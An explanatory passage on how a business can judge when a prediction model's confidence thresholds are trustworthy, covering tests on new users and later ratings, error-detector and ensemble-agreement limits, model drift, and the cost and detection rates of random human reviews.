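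Doku tested the model on users who were new to it and, separately, on ratings from a later period than its training data. The table shows the typical error in stars. The last column uses a different measure of confidence, which is how closely five versions of the model agree.

| Predictions withheld | New users | Later ratings, confidence from counts | Later ratings, confidence from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
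| None | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 5% | 1.034 | 1.023 | 1.014 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.028 | 1.003 |
| 20% | 1.015 | 1.034 | 1.004 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.001 |

For new users, the model lacked data, and the number of ratings per user showed where. Withholding more predictions kept reducing the error. For later ratings, this helped only until 10% of predictions were withheld, and then the error rose above its level with none withheld. A user with hundreds of old ratings gets high confidence even if their taste has since changed. The differences are small and come from one dataset, but they show that a more cautious threshold can increase the error.

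Doku proves when a higher threshold is sure to help. Raising the threshold removes the band of cases just above the old one, so accuracy improves or stays the same only if the model is no more accurate in that band than on the cases above it. A shop can check this by sorting labelled requests into bands by confidence. Among 10,000 hospital stays that a model assigned to care pathways, accuracy rose steadily from 23% in the lowest of five bands to 94% in the highest. The labels have to come from the most recent weeks to reveal problems like the one with later ratings.

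A rise in large errors doesn't show which problem a system has, because such errors roughly tripled from their level in the training data both for new users and for later ratings. Training a second model to spot likely errors didn't solve the problem either. Given one prediction with a large error and one without, it ranked the one with the large error as riskier 71% of the time on the original data and 62% of the time on later ratings. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

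Agreement between several models did better on later ratings, but a shop that relied on it would trust errors that all the models shared. Li and colleagues found 141 situations in which all 14 of the competent fast systems chose a wrong action, although each had answered every factual question about the situation correctly.

The software can change, and so can the customers. When Li and colleagues repeated 2,783 of Jev's decisions five days later, 3.7% of the answers were different. Users of a model that runs on its developer's computers may not know when the model has changed.

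Random reviews of confident requests can detect both kinds of change. Suppose the software decides 800 requests a week with a 3% error rate, employees check 40 of them at random, and the shop treats four or more errors as a warning. A false alarm would occur about once in 32 weeks. If the error rate rose to 10%, the shop would have a 58% chance of a warning each week and would get one in less than two weeks on average. The reviews would cost $160 a week, and the extra errors about $2,240 a week.

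After a warning, the shop should treat the changed requests as a new scope. Employees decide them while the software runs in shadow mode, and the shop uses the new labels to refit the temperature and repeat the threshold test. If the old measure of confidence no longer ranks requests correctly, refitting the temperature isn't enough, and the shop needs a measure that responds to the change, such as agreement between models or a customer's behaviour over the past month.

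Old outcomes can go back into the record if recent ones show that they still apply. But if customers change faster than new labels arrive, the record will always be out of date. The shop should leave those requests to employees or, if someone can catch the software's mistakes in time, let it pay refunds only provisionally.
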